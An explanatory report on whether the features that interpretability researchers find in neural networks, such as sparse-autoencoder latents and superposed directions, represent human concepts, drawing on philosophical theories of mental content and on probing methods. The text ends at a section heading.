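# Do the features found inside neural networks correspond to human concepts?

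## Networks, features and the claim that features are concepts

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts using examples. Reading the weights directly explains little about why the network gives one output and not another. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to explain trained networks by examining the numbers a network computes between input and output. Most work in the field assumes that this internal activity divides into parts that stand for something. Researchers call these parts features and give them names such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "deception".

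To name a feature after a concept is to claim that part of the network represents what people mean by the word. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning among the field's goals, and a monitor that watches a "deception" feature is of little use if the feature tracks something else. The paper also gives reasons for caution about such names. Image classifiers have recognised elephants by the texture of their hide and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them, and one small network learned a form of addition using Fourier transforms, a method that researchers understood only afterwards.

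### Activations, units and directions

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in numbers from earlier layers and computes a new list of numbers, called the layer's activation for that input. A language model reads text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers produces one list per token. Each entry in the list is a unit, or neuron. Just as two numbers fix a point on a plane and three fix a point in a room, an activation with thousands of entries is a point in a space with one axis for each unit.

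A direction in that space is a fixed set of multipliers, one per unit. An activation's reading along a direction is the sum of each unit's value times its multiplier. With multipliers 0.6 and 0.8 and an activation of (2, 1), the reading is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A single unit corresponds to the direction whose multiplier is 1 for that unit and 0 for all others.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode features as directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) divides it into two properties: the activation decomposes into features that one can understand independently of each other, and each feature has its own direction. If two features with directions w₁ and w₂ are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation is x₁w₁ + x₂w₂. Only this representation has to be linear. The computation that detects a dog from pixels, for example,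 can be arbitrarily complicated.

Their main argument for the hypothesis is that networks consist largely of weighted sums, so a unit in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature is a direction. The best-known evidence concerns word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". There are also counterexamples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. This fits the weak form of the hypothesis, that some concepts have directions, better than the strong form, that all do.

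### Why one unit responds to unrelated things

It would be most convenient if each feature had its own unit, with one for red, one for left-facing curves and one for dog snouts, for example. Some image classifiers do contain such units, and Elhage and colleagues point to the curve detectors in the early layers of the image model InceptionV1. They found such units to be rare in large language models. Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several things that people regard as unrelated. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a unit that responds to pictures of both cats and cars.

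A unit may respond to several features simply because the features' directions do not line up with the units' axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes two features whose directions lie along the axes of two units and rotates both directions by 45 degrees. The first feature now contributes 0.71 to each unit, and the second contributes −0.71 to one and 0.71 to the other, so both units respond to both features. The two directions are still at right angles, however, so readings taken along them recover both features exactly.

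Noise during training may also explain why a unit carries parts of several features. Many training procedures switch units off at random, and spreading one feature over several units can make the network less vulnerable to this, but those units then carry parts of other features as well. The explanation that has most shaped the field is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has units, so the features' directions have to overlap.

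### Superposition in two dimensions

Suppose a network has three features to store in a layer with two units. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, but three can be 120 degrees apart, pointing to (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Elhage and colleagues note that this triangle is the best arrangement for three features that are equally important and equally rare.

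If the first feature has the value 1 and the others 0, the activation is (1, 0). Its readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are interference, which arises only because the directions overlap. A rectifier, a standard component of neural networks, replaces every negative number with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. It turns the readings into 1, 0 and 0, which recovers the correct values of all three features from two units.

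The scheme works only if features seldom occur together. If the first two features both have the value 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the rectifier leaves the correct two features at half their strength. If all three have the value 1, the directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when no feature is present. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can tell these two cases apart.

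Small networks can learn such arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress five features of unequal importance into a layer of two units and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

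In these experiments, the researchers chose the features and could check what happened to each one. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a large language model, and Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in these models is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic units are weak evidence for it because they can also arise in networks with no more features than units.

### Sparse autoencoders

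If a model stores features in superposition, researchers can't find them all by inspecting units one by one, or by using older statistical methods that return at most as many directions as there are units. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that researchers train on the first network's activations to find a larger set of directions. It has a dictionary of entries, which this report calls latents, and there are usually several times as many latents as units in the layer. In the standard form that Barez and colleagues describe, the SAE handles an activation h as follows.

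1. The encoder computes a weighted sum of the units for each latent and adds a constant.
2. A rectifier sets the negative results to 0. What remains is the list of latent values, z = ReLU(Wh + b), where ReLU is the rectifier, W holds the encoder's weights and b its constants.
3. The decoder holds one direction for each latent. It multiplies each direction by the latent's value and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction ĥ = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions.
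4. Training adjusts W, b and D to make the following loss small, on average, over a large collection of activations:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The penalty uses the sum of the latents' values. Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but small changes to the weights almost never change the count, so training couldn't use it to adjust them. With a sum, the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every value and lengthening every direction to compensate. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at 1.

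The penalty pushes the SAE towards the directions that the network used, provided that the features are rare and really are directions. In the triangle, for example, suppose the second feature is active, so that the activation is (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary that contains the triangle's three directions can rebuild this with one latent at 1, for a penalty of λ. A dictionary whose directions run along the axes can rebuild it equally well, but needs two latents, at 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37λ.

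Neither term of the loss measures meaning or what the network later does with the activation. A latent is an entry in the SAE's dictionary, and its presence there does not by itself show that the network has a matching feature. The dictionary also doesn't capture everything in the activations. Sharkey and colleagues report a test in which researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE of 16 million latents. The model then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

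A new latent has only a number. To name it, researchers run a large body of text through the model, record the latent's value at every token, and collect the passages where the value is highest. A person or another language model reads these passages and writes a short label for what they have in common. If the passages all concern bridges in San Francisco, for example, the label will mention those bridges. Sharkey and colleagues treat such labels as hypotheses that researchers should test before relying on them.

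### What the word "feature" refers to

Researchers do not agree on what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and hold none of them firmly. The broadest counts any function of the input as a feature, but then "cat plus car" would be as much a feature as "cat". Another limits features to properties of the input that people can understand, which is too narrow because AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, may rely on some chemical structure that no chemist yet recognises. They prefer to define a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit, though they concede that this definition is slightly circular.

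Later definitions differ in what they count as a feature. In *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), features are interpretable properties that neurons encode. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), they are directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word for a unit of the SAE, which is a separate network from the one under study. Bereska and Gavves define features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which don't decompose into simpler independent factors, and intend the definition to apply whether or not humans have a matching concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several usages, including single neurons, directions and the components of circuits (subnetworks that carry out a particular task).

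Much of this disagreement comes from using the word "feature" both for what does the representing and for what is represented. Philosophers of mind call the first the vehicle, which is a physical or computational state, and the second the content. On a map, the blue line is a vehicle and the river is its content. The philosopher Iwan Williams applied the distinction to interpretability in a blog post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, which collects passages where the same authors use "feature" both ways. An influential 2020 paper on circuits by Chris Olah and colleagues describes weights as connecting features, which makes sense only if features are vehicles, because weights connect parts of the network. It also describes neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are contents.

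The definitions conflict less than they seem to when sorted this way. Directions, units, SAE latents and circuit components are all candidate vehicles. Properties of the input and interpretable properties are contents. The large-network definition also names a content, but identifies it by a vehicle that some bigger network would have.

Definitions of "feature" that include a link to human concepts cause more trouble, because they can settle this report's question by stipulation. Barez and colleagues use "feature" for any representation in a model that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept. Under this definition, every feature matches a concept people can grasp, and the open question is whether a given direction or latent counts as a feature. They also define a concept broadly, as a distinct and reusable unit of information that need not have any natural description in human terms.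 Engineers can work with that definition, but it makes the claim that a network has concepts much weaker than most readers will assume.

### Four questions in place of one

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the distinction lets researchers ask separately what a model represents and which of its parts do the representing. They also ask a question from the philosophy of mind, namely what makes a part represent one thing and not another. Judging whether features are human concepts involves four questions, each of which presupposes a positive answer to the one before. Suppose that an SAE trained on an image classifier has produced a latent that researchers have named "dog".

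The latent belongs to the sparse autoencoder (SAE). The classifier may have a corresponding state of its own, or the direction may be a by-product of how the SAE was built. Being able to read information off an activation does not settle which is true. Shi and colleagues warn that one can recover the values of features accurately without identifying the directions in which the network stores them.

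Williams and colleagues use a definition from philosophy, in which a representation is an internal component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and so to drive appropriate behaviour. A state whose value rises when dogs appear would not count as a representation if nothing later in the network used it.

The state might represent dogs, fluffy-looking things, or the mixture of fur and lawn common in photographs of dogs. In all three cases, the images that activate it most strongly would be much the same, and the label "dog" would seem to fit equally well.

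A network could represent something specific for which people have no concept. Bereska and Gavves mention adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a classifier's answer. On one interpretation, these alterations are real features that are useful to the network even though people can't see them.

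## What makes an internal state a representation

Whether the latent named "dog" represents dogs depends on what representation requires, a problem philosophers have studied mainly for minds and brains. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, calls it the content question: what determines what an internal state is about? The answer must depend on the inputs that produce the state, its interactions with other states and the behaviour that results, but philosophers disagree about how.

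The word "cat" is about cats because speakers take it to be. Speakers' own thoughts can't get their meaning this way, because each thought would need a further interpreter, and so on without end. Some states must therefore have content without being interpreted, and theories of content try to explain how, using ordinary facts about causes, history and structure. A researcher who labels a latent gives it meaning as speakers give meaning to a word, but these theories try to explain meaning that doesn't depend on an interpreter.

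### Information and the possibility of error

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains why this fails, using the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. Since both cats and crumpled paper can cause the state, the theory implies that it represents "cat or crumpled paper" and that the person made no mistake. The same reasoning would rule out any other error. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Most philosophers hold that a state represents something only if it can also misrepresent, so a theory that rules out error cannot explain representation.

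The problem can arise without a mistake. If a friend's talk about his childhood dog reminds someone of her childhood cat, her thought about the cat isn't wrong, even though talk of a dog caused it. Language models have many such cases. A latent named "dog" might become active at the word "vet" in a passage that mentions no dog. This could be an error, it could be like a person's thought about an absent dog, or it could be a sign that the latent's content is broader than its name.

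The philosopher Fred Dretske based his account of representation on information, and said that a state R indicates a condition C if, given normal background conditions, C is certain whenever R occurs, or P(C | R) = 1. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door in a neighbourhood where only people ring doorbells. If manufacturers started making the buttons out of nuts and squirrels pressed them, the ringing would no longer indicate a visitor. Representations can be mistaken but indication can't, so Dretske added function. A state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it gets this function when evolution or learning recruits it to guide behaviour because of what it indicates. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" still has the function of indicating the fuel level, so it misrepresents that level when the tank isn't full.

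The main difficulty is that indication requires certainty. Evolution and learning can recruit a state only for something it actually does, so during recruitment the state must never occur without the condition it indicates. If the "dog" latent is active on 1,000 training images, of which 960 show dogs and 40 show foxes, then P(dog | active) is 0.96 and the latent doesn't indicate dogs. But P(dog or fox | active) is 1, so the latent indicates "dog or fox", and the disjunction problem returns.

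Dretske could reply that the foxes appeared only in poor light and that normal conditions exclude poor light. But that requires defining normal conditions without choosing them to get the desired answer. Requiring only a strong correlation would suit neural networks better, since their states are rarely perfectly reliable, but another part of the theory would still have to account for the foxes.

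### The frog and the pellet

The standard test case is a frog that shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In a pond this is usually a fly, but the frog will also snap at a black pellet. The state in the frog's brain that triggers the tongue might represent a fly, food, or a small, dark, moving thing. A frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake if the state represents a fly or food, but has perceived the pellet correctly if the state represents a small, dark, moving thing.

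Teleosemantic theories hold that a state's content depends on the function the state acquired through selection or learning. Fodor objected that functions can't determine whether the frog represents flies or small, dark, moving things. If the two always coincide in the pond, snapping at one is just as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so only pumping is the heart's function. This reply doesn't settle what the frog represents, because the frog got food by detecting something small, dark and moving that was also a fly, and both properties helped cause its success.

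Ruth Millikan's solution is to look at the system that uses the state, which she calls the consumer. The frog's prey-catching system helped its ancestors survive only when there was food where the tongue landed, so the state represents food. The state didn't need to be a reliable sign of food, as long as it coincided with food often enough to benefit them. Critics object that this makes the content too specific. Catching an infected fly didn't help the frog's ancestors, nor did catching a healthy one with a hungry crow nearby, so the content might have to be "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan can exclude constant conditions such as gravity, because on her theory the content includes only conditions that vary with the state. Infections and crows do vary, so this reply doesn't obviously exclude them.

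Paul Pietroski raises a related objection with an invented species, the kimu. They are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill each morning to see something red, such as the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, even though a kimu may never have seen one and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this. She argues that a tortoise can't see that a plant is nutritious either, so what a state represents need not be what causes it.

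Karen Neander argues that the content of a perceptual state depends on what the perceptual system responds to. Selection can favour a response only to properties the system can detect, and the frog's eyes can't detect nutritional value. The frog's state therefore represents something small, dark and moving, and the kimu's state represents red. Errors are still possible, since a frog with a damaged brain will lunge at an experimenter's hand.

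Neander also has to say which part of the causal chain the state represents. Light travels from the fly to the frog's retina, and the state responds to the light as much as to the fly. She answers that the state responds to the fly by responding to the light, and not the reverse, so it represents the fly. Her theory covers less than Millikan's, however. It doesn't cover thoughts about tomorrow, for example, because tomorrow doesn't cause them. Egan notes in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* that Neander restricts the account to low-level cognition that doesn't involve concepts.

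| Theory | What fixes the content | What the frog's state represents | Is snapping at a pellet an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple causal theory | Whatever causes the state | Flies, pellets and anything else that triggers it | No, and nothing else could be |
| Dretske | What the state has the function of indicating | Unsettled between food and the visible pattern | Depends on how one describes the function |
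| Millikan | The condition under which using the state brought success | Food | Yes |
| Neander | What the system has the function of responding to | Something small, dark and moving | No |

The same disagreement arises over the "dog" latent in an image classifier trained on photographs labelled by people. If later layers use the latent to choose a label, it helped during training whenever a photograph was labelled "dog". On Millikan's approach, it therefore seems to represent whatever the labellers called a dog. If they labelled every wolf as a dog, the latent would make no error in responding to a wolf. On Neander's approach, it represents the visual pattern that the network can detect, so responding to a fluffy cushion with that pattern would be no error either. Two researchers could therefore agree on every measurement of the latent and still disagree about whether "dog" is the right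 name for it.

This dispute remains open, and *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports an apparent consensus that no proposed solution is convincing. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan similarly argued that neither informational nor teleological theories identify content as precise as people assume thoughts have. David Papineau and Daniel Dennett see no problem in leaving the frog's content indeterminate. The content of many latents may also be indeterminate, in which case a one-word label would be more precise than what the latent represents.

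### Does training give states a function?

Teleosemantics applies to a network only if the network's states have functions. Most defenders of the theory accept that functions can come from sources other than evolution, including learning. Under Larry Wright's definition, which has shaped much of the later work, Z is the function of X if Z is a result of X's being there and X is there because it does Z.

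Gradient descent, the standard training method, comes close to satisfying this. At each step it calculates how a small change in each weight w would affect the loss L, and then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. After many steps, the weights have their values largely because those values help the network perform well. But gradient descent adjusts a single network, whereas natural selection works on a population of competing variants. Philosophers who think functions require selection among variants can therefore deny that gradient descent creates functions.

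Shea's varitel semantics is less vulnerable to this objection because it allows for several sources of function. The system must first have a task function, which is an outcome that it produces reliably across varying circumstances and that some process has stabilised. That process can be evolution, an organism's own survival, learning from feedback or the deliberate design of artefacts. An internal state then represents a condition if its relation to that condition directly explains how the system achieves the outcome. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) favour this approach for language models, which are shaped by learning rather than evolution.

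For the "dog" latent, the outcome is correctly labelling dogs in many poses and lighting conditions, and training is the stabilising process. If the latent's correlation with dogs, and not its correlation with lawns, explains this success, then it represents dogs. If its correlation with fur explains the success equally well, the theory may not determine which of the two it represents. The best explanation may also depend on the interests of the person giving it, which would make content depend on an interpreter after all. Shea's account therefore needs the explanation to hold whoever gives it.

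Even if gradient descent gives parts of a network functions, not every part has one. Some directions may correlate with a property only as a by-product, just as a heart makes a thumping sound when it pumps blood. SAE latents are more complicated, because the SAE's training could at most give a latent the function of helping to reconstruct activations. To have a function in the original model, the latent must correspond to something that the model's own training shaped.

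Language models also go through more than one stage of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers then train it for other goals, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's outputs and training makes the preferred kind more likely. An internal state could therefore have one function from pretraining and another from later training.

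Biology has a similar problem in deciding which period of selection determines a trait's function. A penguin's flippers descend from wings but no longer have the function of flight, and some philosophers conclude that only recent selection counts. This can include selection that preserves an unchanging trait by removing harmful mutations. By analogy, a direction could acquire a new function in RLHF even if none of its weights changed, provided that the training would have corrected any damage to it. If RLHF would not have corrected the damage, the direction's function would still date from pretraining, or it would have no function, like the vestigial wings of an emu. None of these theories gives a rule for choosing between training stages, so a claim about what a state represents should specify the stage it relies on.

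### Swampman and copied weights

In 1987, Donald Davidson described the best-known objection to theories that make representation depend on history. He imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, assembling an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, talks about philosophy and greets Davidson's friends, who notice nothing unusual. Swampman has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so these theories imply that his brain states have no functions and represent nothing, which many people find hard to believe.

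Dretske replied that intuitions about such cases are unreliable. He imagined a storm in a junkyard assembling a replica of his old Tercel, with a needle on the dashboard that doesn't move with the amount of fuel in the tank. Nobody designed the needle to do anything, so it can't be malfunctioning, even if we're inclined to call it a broken gauge. Millikan and Neander compare their theories to the discovery that water is H₂O. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical composition wouldn't be water, and Swampman's states might likewise resemble thoughts without being about anything. On Shea's more moderate view, Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but they can acquire it as he interacts with the world and learns from the results.

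When a trained network's weights are copied to another computer, the copy shares the original's history, because its weights have the values that training gave the original. A chick's heart similarly owes its function to the hearts of its ancestors. The copied network therefore differs from Swampman, Davidson's duplicate, which exists by coincidence. A duplicate made by a machine that copied Davidson would also differ from Swampman.

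The true equivalent of Swampman is a network with randomly chosen weights that happen to match those of a trained one. For a tiny network of 1,000 weights, each stored in 16 bits, the chance of this is 1 in 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰. It will never happen, but the possibility matters for interpretability because the random network would have the same activations as the trained one and respond identically to every experiment. If content depends on history, the trained network's states could represent things while the random network's states represented nothing. To show that a network's states represent anything, researchers would then need to know how it was made as well as run experiments on it.

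Shea's reply about Swampman is hard to apply to the random network. A network with fixed weights doesn't learn from its successes and failures, so it would not acquire content just by running. The closest equivalent to a stabilising process would be people continuing to use the network because it worked.

The philosopher Rosa Cao argues that making representation depend on history fits poorly with psychology and neuroscience, where researchers posit representations freely. It arguably fits poorly with interpretability too, since the standard experiments there examine what a network does now. Pragmatists about representation conclude that researchers may call a state a representation when doing so helps them explain how the system works. This avoids the Swampman problem but makes the standard depend on what researchers want to explain.

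### Resemblance and inference

Other theories explain representation by shared structure. A map represents a city because the distances between its marks mirror the distances between places. One of Shea's examples is the cognitive map in the rat's hippocampus. Cells in this brain region respond to particular locations, and the relations between cells correspond to relations between those locations.

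Resemblance alone is too easy to find to settle what a state represents. If a network has seven directions arranged evenly around a circle, they mirror the days of the week, but they equally mirror the seven notes of a musical scale. Even if they stand for days, there are 14 ways to match them up, because the week can start at any of the seven points and run in either direction. Shea therefore requires that the system use the correspondence. If the network finds the day three days after Tuesday by moving three steps around the circle, the match with days of the week explains why it gets the right answer, while the match with musical notes does not.

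Landau and Keren make a similar objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that large AI models converge on a shared representation of reality. The evidence for convergence is that different models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. They point out that even if two systems organise their inputs alike, this doesn't determine what any state in either of them represents.

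Conceptual role theories also rely on relations, but these hold between representations. The meaning of "and" lies in the inferences it allows, such as from "it is cold and wet" to "it is wet". Similarly, part of the meaning of "bachelor" is its connection to "unmarried". This approach is the most favourable to language models, because they learn from the contexts in which words occur. A "dog" latent could represent dogs because it leads the model towards "animal" and "barks" and away from "vegetable".

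One objection, known as holism, is that if every relation contributes to meaning, a change to any one of them could change the meaning of every symbol. Another is that relations among symbols don't connect the symbols to anything in the world. Stevan Harnad illustrated this with a person who tries to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more definitions, so the person never learns what any word refers to. Defenders can widen the role to include perception and action, so that seeing a dog or calling one counts too. That helps with a robot or an image classifier, but a model that receives only text has no such connections.

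### Can a text model represent a bridge?

A latent named "Golden Gate Bridge" might represent the bridge itself or only text about it. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the second possibility by imagining an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways. The octopus learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and starts replying to both of them. It has never encountered a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to the people who read them. Bender and Koller expected it to fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. They consider a version in which the castaways never notice the octopus, so its performance can't settle whether its messages have meaning of their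 own.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the answer depends on referential grounding, which is whatever connects a representation to the thing in the world it is about. They separate this from four other things that researchers call grounding: links to sensory and motor representations, links between words, agreement between speakers, and access to a database of facts. Links to sensory representations would not be enough to give a text model referential grounding, because they only connect one internal representation to another. If the model were trained on pictures of the bridge, we would still need to explain what makes its picture representations about the bridge. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They argue that some language models can refer to things in the world because of their causal history,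 particularly if it includes RLHF.

RLHF might matter because each stage of training rewards something different. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the text that people wrote, so when a document repeats the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the model does better by predicting the myth. Whether a latent that helps with passages about the Golden Gate Bridge succeeds also depends on the text, which suggests that the latent represents something like "this passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge".

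In RLHF, someone may ask how long the bridge is and give a wrong answer a low rating. The model's success then depends partly on the bridge, through the person's knowledge of it. This is a reason to think that a state can come to represent the bridge, but it is weaker than it first appears, because a person who believes a falsehood will reward it. Training may therefore favour whatever the judges accept, just as the image classifier's training favoured whatever the labellers called a dog. Other forms of training, such as running a model's code to see whether it works, avoid this problem but cover only some subjects.

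*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that models understand anything. This matters little for naming features, since the label "Golden Gate Bridge" means only that a state is about the bridge. On its own, the pretraining evidence supports the narrower label "text about the Golden Gate Bridge".

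### Stricter and looser standards

William Ramsey argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that many supposed representations don't function as representations. When someone pulls a gun's trigger, the firing pin moves and sets off the cartridge. The pin's movement correlates with the trigger's and has a function, but the pin is only a link in a causal chain, and calling it a representation of the trigger explains nothing. Ramsey thought the same was true of brain cells that only respond to a stimulus and pass on a signal. An internal map better qualifies as a representation because the system uses it to stand in for the thing mapped.

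If removing the "dog" latent stops a classifier from recognising dogs, the latent plays a causal role in recognition, but a firing pin also plays a causal role in firing a gun without representing anything. Dretske's supporters can reply that the latent acquired its role through learning because it carried information about dogs. Ramsey holds that a state can be useful because it correlates with something and still not serve as a representation of it. The theories therefore require different evidence. Williams and colleagues cite Harding (2023), which turns philosophical criteria for representation into tests researchers can run on language models.

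On Egan's deflationary account, a theory of a visual system has to specify the mathematical function that the system computes. Theorists may also describe the system's states as representing edges or faces, but this is a gloss they add to show how the computation helps an animal in its usual surroundings. For an SAE latent, the essential description would be the formula that turns an activation into the latent's value, and "dog" would be a gloss that suits some purposes better than others. Shea objects that this leaves too much to the gloss. Without content, he argues, a theory can identify which activity caused a behaviour but can't explain why that behaviour suits the system's surroundings.

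In the philosophy of science, "representation" also has a different meaning: the relation between a scientist's model and the thing it models. Roman Frigg and James Nguyen hold that this relation depends partly on the model's users, who take the model to stand for a target and use a key to translate its properties into claims about that target. On a map, for instance, the key may translate one centimetre into one kilometre. In a 2023 paper on deep learning models, Eamon Duede warned against confusing this relation with the functional role of representations inside a system.

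Both kinds of representation can occur in the same network. If meteorologists use a network to forecast rain, its output represents tomorrow's rain because they use it that way. That use doesn't determine whether a state inside the network represents rain clouds. Likewise, a researcher who uses a latent to search for pictures of dogs makes it stand for dogs in the scientific sense. The latent may still not be a representation for the network, because the classifier may never use the corresponding direction.

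### How researchers use the word

Scientists who study the brain routinely use the concept of representation, so their usage might favour one of these theories. Favela and Machery (2023) tested this in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* by surveying neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. They sent 14,338 emails, mostly to researchers in the United States, and also advertised online. They received 736 completed surveys and excluded some from the analysis.

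In four studies that varied in their details, participants read short accounts of experiments in which brain cells or a brain area responded to pictures, mainly of faces. They then used a seven-point scale to rate six statements about the response: that it represented the stimulus, carried information about it, was about it, responded to it, processed it or identified it.

- **Scale.** It made almost no difference whether the response came from a single neuron or a whole brain area.
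- **Specificity.** Psychologists were more willing to speak of representation when the area responded only to faces than when it also responded to houses, though the effect was small. Among neuroscientists the difference was not significant.
- **Function.** Showing that the area belonged to a larger network for recognising faces had no detectable effect on whether participants said that it represented faces.
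- **Error.** When an area that normally responded to faces responded once to a house, neuroscientists and psychologists tended to reject the description of this as a misrepresentation.

A large majority in all three disciplines agreed that cognition involves representations. But in the first study, the average neuroscientist or psychologist neither agreed nor disagreed that the brain's response represented the stimulus. Answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two opposed camps. Both groups were more willing to say that the brain responded to the stimulus, processed it or carried information about it.

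Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation may be too imprecise to settle disputes about what a brain area represents. They suggest that scientists could either sharpen the concept or stop using it, without favoring either option. In a commentary on the survey, Richmond (2023) calls this conclusion premature because it assumes that a scientific concept must sort brain activity neatly into representations and everything else. The survey's descriptions were also short, so some participants may have been unsure about the case rather than the concept. The result on function is weaker evidence against teleosemantics than it looks, because the survey described what the brain area contributed to a larger network but gave no history of selection or learning.

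The survey didn't cover interpretability researchers, but the answers give them little reason to borrow a ready-made standard from neuroscience. The respondents' reluctance to speak of misrepresentation is particularly important, because a representation can be wrong, unlike smoke, which merely carries information about fire. A researcher who says that a latent represents dogs, and not just that it responds to them, should be able to say when it would be wrong.

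## Turning the criteria for representation into tests

To show that a latent misrepresents an input, researchers need to find out how the rest of the network uses that latent. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding describes experiments that test this in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. She wrote about language models, but the experiments apply to other neural networks too.

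Harding divides a network at one layer. The upstream part turns an input into an activation at that layer, and the downstream part turns the activation into an output. She also fixes a task, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. The activations for all the task's inputs form a pattern. This pattern represents a property of the inputs, such as whether a word is a noun, if it meets three criteria:

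1. Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
2. Use: the network uses that information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

Philosophers with different theories accept some version of these criteria, and Shea's account includes all three. Harding offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions, though she thinks researchers could treat them roughly as such in many experiments. Because the experimenter chooses the task, the tests show what a layer represents relative to that task. Researchers can therefore use them without settling whether a text model can refer to a real bridge.

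### Measuring information with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations. To test for nouns and verbs, they collect activations for many words, label each word, and train the probe to give a probability for each label. They then test it on examples not used in training.

The usual score for a probe is the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. The loss is 1 bit if p is always 0.5, and 0.2 bits if p is always 0.87.

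Harding follows Pimentel and colleagues in using this loss to measure information. The information that an activation h carries about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activation, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Even an ideal reader of the activation would be left with H(Z | h), so no probe can have a lower expected loss. This gives

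I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − loss

If half the words are nouns and half are verbs, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether a word is a noun or a verb. If nine words in ten are nouns and the rest are verbs, H(Z) is only 0.47 bits, so the same loss shows that the activations carry at least 0.27 bits.

The bound can show that the information is present, but not that it is absent. A loss of 1 bit shows that this probe failed, but a better one might succeed. Harding counts the information criterion as met if researchers can find a probe whose loss is below a chosen threshold.

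Reading a property from a layer's activations with a probe is an easy test to pass, because activations preserve most of what was in the input. A powerful probe can compute almost any property of the input, even if the network hasn't. Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this with a control task, in which words are given random labels. "River" might always count as a verb, and "sing" as a noun. Only a probe that memorises individual words can do well at this. If a probe of the same design succeeds on the control task, then success with real nouns and verbs is weak evidence about what the layer represents.

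Even a probe that can't memorise reveals little about how the network works. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) points out that different mechanisms can produce the same probing accuracy.

### Removing the information

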